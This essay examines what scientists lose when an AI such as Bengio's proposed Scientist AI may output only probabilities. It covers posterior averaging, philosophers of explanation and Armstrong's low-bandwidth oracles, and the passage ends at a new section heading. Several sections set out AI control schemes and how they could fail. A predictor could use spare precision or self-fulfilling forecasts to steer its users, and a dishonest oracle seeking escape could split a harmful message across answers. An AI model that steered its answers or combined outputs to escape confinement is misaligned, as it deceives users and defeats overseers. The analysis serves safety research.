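# Communicating scientific theories through an AI that outputs only probabilities

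## What a probability-only AI can say, and why anyone would restrict it

A probability-only AI takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. It doesn't write reports, hold conversations or carry out tasks. Researchers who worry about losing control of very capable AI have proposed such systems as a safer alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps. The most detailed proposal is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in June 2025. Scientist AI is still a plan, and LawZero aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, published in November 2026. Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

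A probability is enough for a guardrail, but scientists usually want more. A system might correctly predict which patients a drug will help because its network contains an accurate model of the disease, but a doctor who sees only the predictions doesn't learn that model. How much the doctor loses depends on exactly what the restriction withholds.

### The predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a predictor as a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each query. A query is a pair (x, y), where y is the statement in question and x is a context to take as true. The number estimates the probability of y given x, and the system stores it to a fixed precision of B bits. The function is stateless, so it keeps no record of earlier queries and its output depends only on the current one.

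Each statement must be either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, as does a statement that a certain person prefers red, but "Red is the best color" does not. Many of the most important statements are latent, meaning that nobody observes directly whether they are true and the predictor has to infer it from other evidence. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of people who say the Earth is flat. The training data record that somebody made the claim. That the Earth is flat is a separate, latent statement with its own probability, which need not rise just because many people believe it.

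Bengio's full design includes a generator, which writes candidate explanations for the predictor to score, and the system can return those explanations along with its answer. The probability-only interface is stricter and gives the user only the predictor's probabilities, rounded to a fixed precision.

### A theory, a posterior and an average

Suppose a predictor has trained on the records of patients with some disease, which cover five quantities: a gene's activity, a protein's level, inflammation, scarring and organ function. A theory is a set of claims about what exists and what causes what, from which many predictions follow. The core of a theory of this disease is a causal graph, a loop-free diagram with an arrow from each quantity to those it directly affects. There are 29,281 possible graphs for five quantities. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on neural networks that learn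 to sample such structures, notes that this is few enough for a computer to list them all and calculate the exact probability of each.

Together, those probabilities form the posterior over theories, which is how probable each competing theory is once the data are taken into account. Each theory's share is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data if the theory were true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives shorter theories higher priors, with ten extra bits of description dividing a theory's prior by 1,024. More than one theory can remain probable, because some graphs fit purely observational data equally well however much data there is, as *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) points out. If the gene affects the protein and the protein affects inflammation,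 the records will show the same pattern of correlations as if both arrows ran the other way, or as if the protein affected both of the others. Telling these graphs apart takes an experiment or outside knowledge.

A prediction is a different thing again. To answer a query, an ideal predictor averages over the theories, weighting each by its posterior probability:

P(y given x) = sum over theories T of P(T given x) × P(y given x and T)

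Suppose theory A is that the protein drives the inflammation, and rival theory B is that the inflammation drives the protein. The query is whether inflammation will fall if doctors give a drug that lowers the protein. The chance is 0.9 under A, and 0.1 under B because some patients improve anyway. If the data give A a probability of 0.75 and B a probability of 0.25, and the choice of drug is not evidence for either theory, the answer is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Nearly all of that, 0.675, comes from theory A.

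Suppose the data had instead put all the probability on a theory C, in which the gene drives both the protein and the inflammation, and the drug happens to suppress the gene in seven patients out of ten. The answer would again be 0.70, but different research would be needed. When the probability is split between theories A and B, a laboratory experiment on the direction of one arrow would move the answer to 0.9 or 0.1, and it would be foolish to start a large trial without it. Under theory C, that experiment would change nothing, and the useful work is to find out which patients respond. Only somebody who already had theories A and B, and knew what each implied about the drug, could work backwards from 0.70 to the weights.

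The averaging protects against overconfidence, though it also hides the individual theories. Bengio and colleagues imagine two equally good explanations of the data, only one of which implies that an action is harmful. A system that settles on one explanation may pick the reassuring one and report no danger. If the chance of harm is 0.8 under one explanation and zero under the other, the average is 0.4, and a guardrail would stop the action.

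### Why restrict the output to a number

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues base their safety case on three ingredients that make an AI an agent: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, or the ability to act in the world. They argue that the main dangers of losing control require all three, so removing one would be enough for most purposes. They keep the intelligence and try to limit the other two for redundancy. The training is meant to prevent goals from forming. The restriction on output limits affordances, because a system that can only state its best estimate of a probability has very little ability to act. The idea is related to older proposals for "oracles" that would answer questions through a deliberately narrow channel.

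The stronger argument for the restriction is that each consistent query has exactly one correct probability. Narrow output is not enough, since even a single yes or no can do harm if the system is free to choose which to give. Bengio and colleagues (2026) formally require the quantity that training minimises to be zero for the Bayesian posterior and greater than zero for every other predictor. At that minimum, the prior, the data and the query determine every answer, which leaves no choice that could serve a hidden aim. A predictor that shaded an answer to steer its user would no longer be at the minimum and would, at least in principle, be measurably wrong. Prose allows more choice, because many explanations of the same fact can all be true while stressing different things.

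Two measures, width and free choice, make the comparison exact. The width of an output is the number of bits it can carry, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed outputs. A probability rounded to a whole percent can take 101 values, from 0 to 100, so its width is about 6.7 bits. Free choice is the part of the width that the correct answer does not fix, so something other than the truth could determine it. If four answers would all pass as correct, the free choice is 2 bits. If only one would, the free choice is zero, which is the ideal for a predictor at any precision.

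In the disease example, naming one of the 29,281 graphs takes about 15 bits. Three whole-percent answers can carry more than that, so the theory fits through the interface. But the predictor can only score a statement that somebody else has written, and the user may not know which graph to write. Naming a graph can also give the AI free choice. If three graphs fit the data equally well and have equal priors, an AI that must name one of them has about 1.6 bits of free choice, while a predictor that returns one third for each has none.

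The restriction limits only what the predictor can do by itself. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that one can build an agent from a predictor by asking how likely each possible action is to achieve some goal. Any goals then come from the person or program asking the questions. The argument from one correct answer concerns goals hidden in the predictor, so it offers no protection against a user with bad goals.

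### Where the argument fails

Some queries have no correct answer. The probability of y given x is the probability of both together divided by the probability of x. If x is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and every number satisfies the training objective equally well. This would happen if the context of a query about the disease stated both that the protein drives the inflammation and that it has no effect on it. Training would then leave all 6.7 bits of the answer unconstrained. The remedy in the 2025 paper is to detect and refuse such contexts, along with those whose probability falls below some small threshold, particularly where harm could result, since numerical error can make those answers nearly as arbitrary. These refusals matter little for a guardrail, but they may be a greater limitation in research, because a bold hypothesis often looks very improbable at first, and a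 scientist may want to ask what would follow if it were true.

Approximation error is harder to refuse. A network would give the single correct answer at the global optimum of training, but Bengio and colleagues say that a trained network will not reach it. Current language models, which have not been trained in the proposed way, give some idea of the starting point. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven of them on the averaging sum. Each model gave the probability of an event directly. In separate calls, it gave the probability of each hidden state, such as whether a news source was careful or careless, and the probability of the event in each state. The average of the event's probabilities across the states, weighted by how probable each state is, should equal the direct answer. For the two best models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the weighted average and the direct answer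 differed by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Rewording a question also changed the answers, and for some models a mismatch remained under every wording.

Other tests find larger gaps. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events about the next day's return on a stock, then calculated how far the answers were from any set that obeys the laws of probability. The average distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for the most consistent model to 20 for the least, and rounding could explain only a tiny fraction of even the smaller figure. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the distance tenfold. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) suggests that the language model Qwen3.8-27B does not even have one definite probability to report. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should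 add up to one, but the sum was off by an average of 0.29 when the researchers read them from the model's first output token and 0.12 when the model wrote them out, and the two methods erred in opposite directions.

A user who has to tolerate errors cannot tell an unintended error from a deliberate nudge. Judging the models by their consistency also makes them look more accurate than they are. In the tests by Potash, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were much further from the truth than from its own averages, by the equivalent of about eight percentage points near even odds, though some of the questions described their evidence only in vague words. If a user had to accept anything within eight points of the truth, 17 whole-percent values would be acceptable, and the AI could choose a little over 4 of the 6.7 bits.

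In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues respond instead that a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries to bring about a serious harm. They argue that such patterns are rare among untrained networks, and that training which never rewards the consequences of an answer does not directly encourage them. They prove a bound on the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor, assuming that training does not accidentally concentrate on the rare dangerous cases. The bound makes steering improbable, which is a weaker assurance than having one correct answer, because a predictor at that optimum would have no room to steer.

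A forecast that changes the outcome it predicts causes problems even when it is accurate. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) describes a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. If the answer is 0.1, investors stay away and 0.1 is right. If it is 0.9, the company thrives and 0.9 is right. An answer of 0.8 would also be right, though unstable. The choice among these three answers therefore determines the start-up's chance of success. In a more extreme example from the paper, a marker moves left or right at random along a line, with odds that depend on the published forecast, and any forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 makes itself true. If forecasts are given in whole percents, 51 values are correct, so about 5.7 of the forecast's 6.7 bits are a free choice.

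In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking such questions counterfactually, as in "How likely is success if nobody ever sees the answer?" Heitzig objects that the founder will see it, so the answer describes a world she is not in. The 2026 design instead has the predictor estimate what would happen if a given forecast were published, and that estimate is again unique. The scaffold, the ordinary program code around the predictor, then chooses which self-consistent forecast to publish, and it must follow written criteria that outsiders can audit. Heitzig would remove this choice by having a fixed rule determine a set of values to publish. This makes the forecast vaguer. In a worked version of the start-up story, the rule that treats all the self-consistent answers alike gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90.

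This problem mostly doesn't affect queries about the disease graph, because predictions don't change whether a protein drives inflammation in a patient's body. It does affect a query about whether the drug will reach the market by 2030, because the company's investors may also read the answer and act on it.

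## The view that answers are enough

Those least concerned about restricting the AI to probabilities think very little is lost. On this view, science is valuable because it tells people what will happen, so a reliable predictor provides most of what they need even if nobody ever sees its theories.

### Prediction as the aim of science

Instrumentalism is the view that scientific theories are tools for predicting observations and should be judged only by their predictions. An instrumentalist uses equations about electrons to predict what a meter will read, but does not conclude from accurate predictions that the equations describe what electrons are like. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave a classic statement of the idea in 1906, when he defined a physical theory as a system of mathematical propositions that represents experimental laws, and denied that it is an explanation. For a strict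 instrumentalist, a theory could add nothing important to a perfect predictor. The physicist David Deutsch has attacked this conclusion by imagining an oracle that predicts the outcome of every experiment.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defends a more moderate view, constructive empiricism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning that everything they imply about observable things and events is true, including events that nobody happens to observe. Unlike an instrumentalist, he takes theories literally, so the claim that electrons exist is either true or false. But a scientist can use that claim in calculations and explanations without believing it.

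Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the right answer depends on what the questioner wants to know. He tells a story about a tower whose shadow spoils tea on a terrace. The owner explains the shadow's length by the tower's height, the sun's course and trigonometry. A housemaid says that the owner killed a woman he loved and made the tower tall enough for its shadow to reach the terrace where he had first declared his love. In her account, the shadow explains the tower's height. The geometry is the same in both accounts and does not determine which quantity explains the other.

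Van Fraassen concludes that explanation is an application of science rather than part of pure science, and that a theory's power to explain is no extra evidence that it is true. Newton's theory of gravitation explains the tides well, although physicists no longer think it is true. A preference for simple explanations can even lead people to choose a less probable answer. In a 2007 experiment described in the encyclopedia, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked people to choose between one disease and a combination of two as the cause of a patient's symptoms. Most chose the combination only when it was ten times as common as the single disease. A well-calibrated predictor would have favoured the combination whenever it was more probable.

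These arguments are not enough to justify a probability-only AI. Van Fraassen denies that explanation is a separate aim of science, but he still thinks scientists need theories, above all to design experiments. He also values the search for explanations because it is a search for theories that describe the world accurately and in detail. Someone could accept his whole position and still want an AI to provide its theories as working tools.

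Van Fraassen's account of explanation is also disputed. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon, both philosophers of science, argue that it faces a dilemma. If van Fraassen sets no limits on which facts are relevant to a why-question, anything can explain anything. If he sets limits strict enough to prevent this, he has to admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observations. In that case, a probability-only interface would withhold more than a convenience. Few philosophers have adopted van Fraassen's view, but scientists may be closer to it. A 2020 survey by Beebe and Dellsén, cited in the encyclopedia, found that scientists' attitudes were largely in line with his.

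### What a number can do

The engineering case does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. A guardrail needs only numbers to decide whether to allow an action. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining. It converts each probability of harm p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and subtracts the value for abstaining from the value for acting. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system withholds its output and can switch to a safe fallback.

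Suppose one action would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 5%, and another would raise it from 50% to 54%. Both increases are four percentage points, but the first raises the log-odds by 1.65 and the second by only 0.16. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first action and allow the second. Nobody has to know how the harm would come about to apply this rule, though an engineer who wanted to make the blocked action safe would need to find out.

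A second argument is that people already have plenty of theories, and a predictor could rank them. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor need not follow the scientific consensus, and divides its probability among rival published theories according to how well they fit direct observations. A doctor who had already thought of theories A and B from the disease example could ask about each and get 0.75 and 0.25, the weights that the single answer of 0.70 did not show.

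The doctor could also use the predictor to choose between experiments, because it can supply every number needed to compare them. Suppose the doctor can afford only one of two tests. The first gives the drug to one patient, whose inflammation will fall with probability 0.9 under theory A and 0.1 under theory B. If it falls, the probability of A rises from 0.75 to 0.96, and if it doesn't, the probability drops to 0.25. The second test is a tissue stain that comes out positive with probability 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B. A positive result would raise the probability of A only to 0.82, and a negative result would lower it only to 0.67. On average, the first test removes 0.41 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which theory is right, and the second removes 0.02.

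The predictor might replace some slow experiments. A chemist with 10,000 candidate compounds could ask how likely each one is to bind to a protein, and then test only the fifty most likely to bind. But this works only where the existing data contain the answer in some form that nobody has extracted. If the data give theory A a probability of 0.75, asking the predictor again produces no new evidence, and somebody has to run the experiment.

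### An oracle with a short list of answers

So far we have assumed that the predictor is honest. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) ask what people could safely learn from a dishonest one. They assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, that its goal is to escape confinement, and that at least one message would get it released. Their low-bandwidth oracle can't send that message because it has to choose its answer from a short list.

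People first write the list of possible answers, leaving out any that might lead to an escape. The oracle picks one answer. People act on it and, after a set period, calculate a reward from the outcome. If the question is which of 1,000 shares will do best over the next week, the reward can be (1,000 − rank)/999, which is 1 for the best share and 0 for the worst. The episode then ends, and the oracle must give no weight to anything that happens afterwards.

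This last condition matters because several harmless answers can add up to a harmful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, and that somebody wants to choose among 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. That person could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, but this is safe only if people can verify and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. Otherwise, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

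In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles and gave an example. A funder has a million possible AI safety projects and doesn't know which would do best. The oracle names team A, and the funder draws team B at random. The funder supports both for a year and then judges which did better. If team A did better, the oracle gets its reward.

The funder compares team A with the random team because ranking all million projects would require funding them all. If the projects have a fixed order of merit, the one at rank k beats a randomly drawn rival with probability (1,000,000 − k)/999,999, which has the same form as the reward for picking shares. Funding these two teams therefore gives the oracle the same incentive, on average, as a complete ranking would.

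However, the incentive to choose the best project over other very good ones is weak. The best project always wins and the thousandth-best wins 99.9% of the time, so an oracle that names the thousandth-best loses almost no reward. Rewarding only a win also favours a dependable project over one that would probably fail but might transform the field. The 2017 version addresses this second problem by basing the reward on how much better the chosen project was.

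Armstrong concedes that, in exchange for this safety, people can no longer ask whatever they like or have a long discussion to clarify what a question means. The funder learns which team to support but not why. The answer is also not especially narrow, since naming one of a million teams takes about 20 bits, as much as a predictor uses to give three probabilities to the nearest percent. The funder also has to be sure that supporting any of the million teams would be safe.

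Judges may also favour a team if they know the oracle picked it. To avoid this, one contestant proposed using a list of a million experiments. The oracle ranks them all, and a program picks three at random for people to carry out without seeing the ranking. Experts then rank the three results, and the oracle scores only if its order matches theirs. Afterwards the program reveals the oracle's top ten experiments in random order. This keeps the experts impartial, but naming ten experiments out of a million takes about 178 bits, far more than naming one team.

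Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* Two forum users, Wei Dai and William_S, shared the $350 prize for the low-bandwidth oracle. Wei Dai's oracle would name a place to look for evidence of a serious crime, such as a basement or a browser history at certain coordinates. The police would search there, and the oracle's reward would depend on how serious the crime turned out to be. William_S's oracle would help people criticize a plan for building a safe AI. They would list possible lines of criticism, the oracle would pick one, and they would spend equal time on that one and on another drawn at random. The oracle would get its reward if its choice proved more useful.

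In both winning entries, people use the oracle only to learn where to look. The police find the evidence and the planners work out the flaw, so they get reasons without needing them from the oracle. This is probably the best argument that a short answer can be enough, but it only works if people can recognise what they find.

The contest also produced evidence against this view, because the strongest ideas used prose when it was available. Armstrong gave a separate $350 prize for questions to an oracle that can write at length but earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer. The best entries used it to predict what people would have achieved by doing difficult work themselves. Wei Dai, who won this prize too, suggested having it predict the best future posts on an AI safety forum.

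### Predictors already in use

Scientists already rely on predictors that output no theory. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns the positions of its atoms, with a confidence score for each part of the chain. It does not describe how the chain folds into that shape. Structural biologists often use the predicted shape as a starting point for interpreting their own X-ray or electron microscope data. This speeds up the experiment, and the data can then correct errors in the prediction.

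Weather forecasters use AI in a similar way. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began routinely using an AI system trained on records of past weather. The centre runs it alongside its physics-based model, which also helps estimate the current conditions that the AI starts from. During that year's hurricane season, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consulted an experimental Google DeepMind model along with their conventional ones.

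These tools show that people will act on answers without a theory when the answers have a good record. A forecaster finds out within days whether a forecast was right, and thousands of such checks can justify trust in a system that nobody fully understands. The tools are weaker evidence that theories are unnecessary, because their users already know a great deal of chemistry or atmospheric physics and use it to spot mistakes. The tools also output much more than a single probability. A protein structure can contain the coordinates of thousands of atoms, and a biologist can notice things in it that no one thought to ask about.

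### Tasks that need only an answer

Answers are enough when the options are already listed and the choice among them depends only on how likely each outcome is. Suppose a town can treat its roads for $10,000, and ice on untreated roads would cost it $100,000. The town should treat them whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. If two forecasting systems both put the chance at 30%, it should treat the roads whichever system it uses, even if their models of the atmosphere have nothing in common. The same reasoning applies to a guardrail that blocks an action when the probability of harm is too high.

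Bare answers are also enough when a correct one is easy to confirm. In another of Wei Dai's entries, the oracle would name a location in a program and a type of bug. Experts could look there to see whether the bug exists, and a wrong answer would waste little more than the time they spent looking.

The disease example meets the first condition for a doctor who only has to decide whether to prescribe the drug to the next patient. The doctor can weigh a 0.70 chance that inflammation will fall against the side effects and the price. That probability is not enough for a researcher who has to decide what to study next and has not thought of theories A, B and C.

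## The view that science cannot do without explanations

The opposing view is that predictions, however accurate, are not enough even for practical work. Deutsch argues for this in *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, by imagining that an alien scientist gives humanity an oracle that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. If instrumentalists are right, people who have the oracle would need theories only for entertainment.

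### Deutsch's oracle

Deutsch asks how anyone would use the oracle to build a spaceship. Engineers could describe a design and a test flight, and the oracle would predict how the flight would go. But they would have to produce the design themselves. If the oracle predicted that the ship would explode on takeoff, it could not tell them how to prevent the explosion. To figure that out, they would first have to understand how the ship was supposed to work.

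Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments, not theories. Test pilots could use simulators and physicists could do without particle accelerators, but somebody would still have to think of each theory and a way to test it. He adds that we already have such an oracle in the physical world, which gives us the result of any experiment we carry out but no explanation. The alien oracle is better only where describing an experiment is easier than doing it. Deutsch probably undervalues convenience, since a one-second query might replace a ten-year drug trial, but somebody would still have to choose which drug to test.

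Some working scientists have reached a similar conclusion. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) also imagine an oracle that is always right and say that scientists would not be satisfied with it. If a computer found the best material yet for storing energy, the material might transform batteries. But in their view, chemists would have gained no understanding unless they could use the underlying principles elsewhere without the computer. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (2024) describes accurate predictions that do not come from intelligible theories as a new type of scientific crisis.

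These arguments conflate several losses. People who receive only predictions must already know which questions to ask. They don't learn how to repair a design that fails. They gain no new concepts, whereas general relativity gave physicists the idea of curved spacetime as well as slightly better predictions. They have less information for deciding whether to distrust an answer. They also get no general idea to apply in another field.

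LawZero accepts much of this about its own predictor. *The Scientist AI*, an overview of the project by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, says that a component that provides only probabilities lacks many abilities that scientific inquiry requires. It lists generating hypotheses, questioning explanations, crafting coherent narratives, asking insightful questions, and identifying meaningless ones. Their design adds a generator to supply these abilities. The list includes choosing questions and searching for new ideas, but not repairing designs or applying an idea in another field.

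### Why a test needs an explanation

Deutsch later made the stronger claim, in a footnote to *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory* (2016), that strictly explanationless predictions cannot exist. He argued that a testable theory must at least explain why a particular experiment would test it, which means explaining which variables would and would not confound the result.

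Suppose doctors check the 0.70 prediction from the disease example by giving the drug to 100 patients, and inflammation falls in only 40 of them. The doctors then discover that half the patients were also taking a steroid and that most had their blood taken in the morning. Either fact may or may not have spoiled the test. To decide whether the predictor was wrong, the doctors need some account of what affects inflammation.

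This shows that people rely on explanations when they test predictions, but not that the AI has to provide them. The doctors could use what they already know about steroids, or ask the predictor how much a steroid would change the result. They could also judge the predictor by its record, as weather forecasters do, which requires no theory of inflammation. But a good record with past patients supports the next prediction only if the next patient is similar in relevant ways, and deciding what is relevant again takes some explanation.

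Deutsch's 2016 paper also rejects the idea behind the predictor's design, that evidence makes theories probable. He expects even the best theories to be false, since quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other. One can accept the argument about the spaceship without going this far, but his point matters to users because a well-calibrated predictor might give nearly every theory in physics a very low probability of being exactly true. Someone who asked only about truth would then discard theories that are accurate enough for almost any purpose.

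### What an explanation lets people do

Whether a better predictor would avoid the five losses depends on what an explanation provides. The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation tells people what would have happened if things had been different. In *Explanation, Invariance, Intervention* (1997), he says that it places an outcome among alternatives and shows which conditions determine the one that occurs.

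The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The strength of the field is

E = λ / (2π ε₀ r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Coulomb's law, which describes the force between charges, explains this formula. Together with the shape of the wire, it implies that the field halves when the distance doubles. It also gives the field that would result if somebody bent the wire into a loop. The colour of the wire is no part of the explanation, because changing it would leave the field as it was.

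Woodward's what-if questions are about interventions. An intervention changes a cause in a way that can alter the effect only through that cause, as a randomised experiment aims to do. This is why a correlation like the one between the protein and the inflammation does not explain anything by itself.

By this standard, a predictor that answers questions about interventions provides much of what an explanation does, but only one answer at a time. A user could ask about the field at ten distances and notice the pattern. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* accepts the range and precision of someone's predictions as a rough measure of understanding. It adds that science also requires people to make their knowledge explicit and communicate it, which predictive ability does not guarantee.

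Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that early versions of Woodward's account cannot show why a high-level explanation is ever better than a more detailed one, since the detailed one answers more what-if questions. If explanations are judged by how many such questions they answer, a complete printout of the predictor's network might count as an excellent explanation, even though nobody could use it.

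The philosopher Henk de Regt defines scientific understanding partly by a theory's usefulness to a person. His account, set out in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003), treats understanding as a skill in using a theory. As Krenn and colleagues summarise it, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to them if they can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of fast-moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside. Someone who has to consult a predictor for each container and temperature may get more accurate numbers, but lacks that skill.

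Using the predictor might help a person acquire understanding. A chemist could guess each answer before asking and gradually learn to anticipate the results. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, notes that people seem able to use opaque algorithms to produce new understanding. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* finds that deep neural networks typically don't meet the conditions for providing understanding directly, but that using them can contribute to it in other ways.

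### Losses that shrink

Deutsch's oracle predicts only what an experiment would show. The predictor proposed by Bengio and colleagues also assigns probabilities to statements about hidden causes and about what would happen if somebody intervened.

Being able to ask about causes makes repair much easier. Suppose engineers ask how likely their ship is to explode on takeoff, and the answer is 0.90. They then ask how likely it is that an explosion, if there is one, would start at a seal in the fuel line, and the answer is 0.96. When they ask how likely an explosion would be with a seal that stays flexible in the cold, the answer falls to 0.06, so they know what to change. Deutsch's oracle could have given them the last figure, because a flight with the new seal is an experiment, but it could not have directed them to the seal.

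The engineers still have to think to ask about seals. But a failed design comes with a list of parts, and they can ask about each one. A fault that arises only when several parts interact would take more queries, and a fault of a kind nobody has considered might not appear on any list.

De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, apply de Regt's account to technology. They point out that a taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but not to deal with a breakdown. A designer needs to know how the car's structure produces its performance, which they propose testing with what-if questions about changes to the structure. A predictor could answer those questions for the designer. This would make a repair possible without giving the designer the understanding that the questions are meant to test.

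Questions about a past accident are harder, such as whether a particular ship would have survived with a different seal. To answer, the predictor would have to change the seal while holding fixed everything else about that day, including chance events that nobody recorded. The causal models in the design by Bengio and colleagues contain variables for such events, so the question can have a definite answer. But nobody can rerun the flight to check the answer, so investigators would have to trust the predictor's causal model.

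The loss of scope, meaning the range of cases an idea applies to, including those in other fields, also shrinks. The encyclopedia gives the example of Hooke's law, F = −kX, where F is the force exerted by a spring, X is how far it has stretched and k is its stiffness. The law fails if the spring stretches so far that it breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range, but it also fails where the effects of general relativity become important.

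A user could find these limits with a series of queries. For one spring, the predictor might give a 0.99 chance that Hooke's law is accurate to within 1% at an extension of 5 centimetres, 0.95 at 10 and 0.02 at 30. The user would learn where the law stops working without learning why. Similarly, a researcher who suspects that a protein drives inflammation in one disease could use a program to put the same question to the predictor for 500 other diseases. The answers might reveal connections that a specialist with a good explanation would never have looked for.

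### When to distrust an answer

Deutsch argues that even weather forecasts need explanations, because they help people judge how reliable a forecast is and what else might happen. He would take more precautions against a forecast wind if its cause were a distant hurricane than if it were a nearby area of high pressure. The predictor largely meets this need, because he could ask it how likely it is that a hurricane will cause the wind, and how likely the wind is to exceed a dangerous speed.

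Without an explanation, users have a harder time judging whether the predictor has gone wrong. Suppose a drug leaves the body through the kidneys, and almost none of the patients in the training data had kidney disease. A doctor who knew how the body removes the drug would worry about giving it to someone with failing kidneys. A doctor who saw only the 0.70 might leave the patient's kidneys out of the query, and the answer would be an average over more typical patients. A good predictor would become less certain if told about the kidneys, but the doctor needs a reason to mention them.

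Further queries cannot fully solve this problem, because all the answers come from the same predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even the exact posterior can be mistaken if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. The answers could then agree with one another and still be wrong. A user can check the individual steps of an explanation against other knowledge, though a convincing explanation may also be false.

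### Losses that remain

Someone still has to choose the question, even if every answer is correct. Deutsch notes that scientists reject most theories without testing them, because they are bad explanations. His example is the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. A predictor could filter out such theories by giving them a probability near zero. It can also help people choose between experiments they have already described, as the doctor did with the two tests. But it does not propose a better theory or another experiment.

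De Jong and De Haro distinguish three ways of working with technology. An operator already has a device and an aim, a designer has an aim but needs a device, and an innovator has to choose the aim as well as find a device. One of their examples is the microwave oven, which came from using radar technology to heat food. An AI that outputs only probabilities could have confirmed beforehand that this would work, but only for somebody who had already thought of cooking with radar.

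The predictor also doesn't supply concepts that nobody has named. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, observes that many methods of finding causes give different results depending on which variables the researcher uses. Suppose doctors measure two proteins as one because their test can't tell them apart. Lowering one gives a 0.9 chance that inflammation will fall, and lowering the other gives a 0.1 chance. If a treatment is equally likely to lower either one, a query about "lowering the protein" returns 0.5, which is correct but combines two different causes.

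The missing idea may be easy to put into words. The statement "this test measures two proteins with different effects on inflammation" uses only familiar terms, and the predictor might give it a probability of 0.95. But the doctors see that figure only if one of them thinks of the statement. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network's internal representations might contain beliefs that no statement in the system's language expresses, and no query could reach such beliefs directly.

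Krenn and colleagues describe a case that shows how much a richer output can help. Chemists used computers to search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure. They expected a dense arrangement of ordinary ammonia molecules, NH₃, but the search found stable layers that alternated between NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acid-base chemistry. It has since become a general principle that scientists can apply to matter under high pressure without running a simulation. A probability-only predictor could have assigned a high probability to the layered structure being stable, but only if the chemists had suggested that structure first.

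### The best instrumentalist reply

An instrumentalist can accept that the oracle's users need good questions but deny that they need true explanations. De Regt points out in *Scientific understanding* that scientists often gain understanding from models that seem highly unrealistic or even fictional. For the instrumentalist, a theory is a tool for thinking of things to try, and any other source of suggestions could serve the same purpose. Evolution, for example, produced eyes and wings through variation and selection, without using explanations. Similarly, a program could make random changes to a mousetrap and keep the designs that the oracle rated highest.

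This works well when the search is small or when each improvement raises the predicted chance of success. Suppose a spaceship has 100 parts, each with one alternative version. If replacing a single part would prevent the explosion, 100 queries are enough to find it. If the engineers had to replace five particular parts together, and replacing only some of them made no difference, they would have about 75 million combinations to try. At 1,000 queries a second, that would take 21 hours. If they had to replace ten parts together, they would have about 17 trillion combinations, and the search would take almost 550 years.

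An explanation could greatly shorten the search, for instance by showing that the ship explodes because it overheats and that only a dozen of the parts affect cooling. The instrumentalist can answer that queries about hidden causes would also reveal the overheating, and that the explanation is valuable only because it saves time. This is a good answer for repairs, because the program already has a list of parts and a clear measure of success. It is less convincing when people don't yet know what to vary or what to aim for. For example, a program that only varies the parts of a mousetrap will not suggest sealing the hole where the mice get in.

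## The view that theories can be rebuilt from many narrow queries

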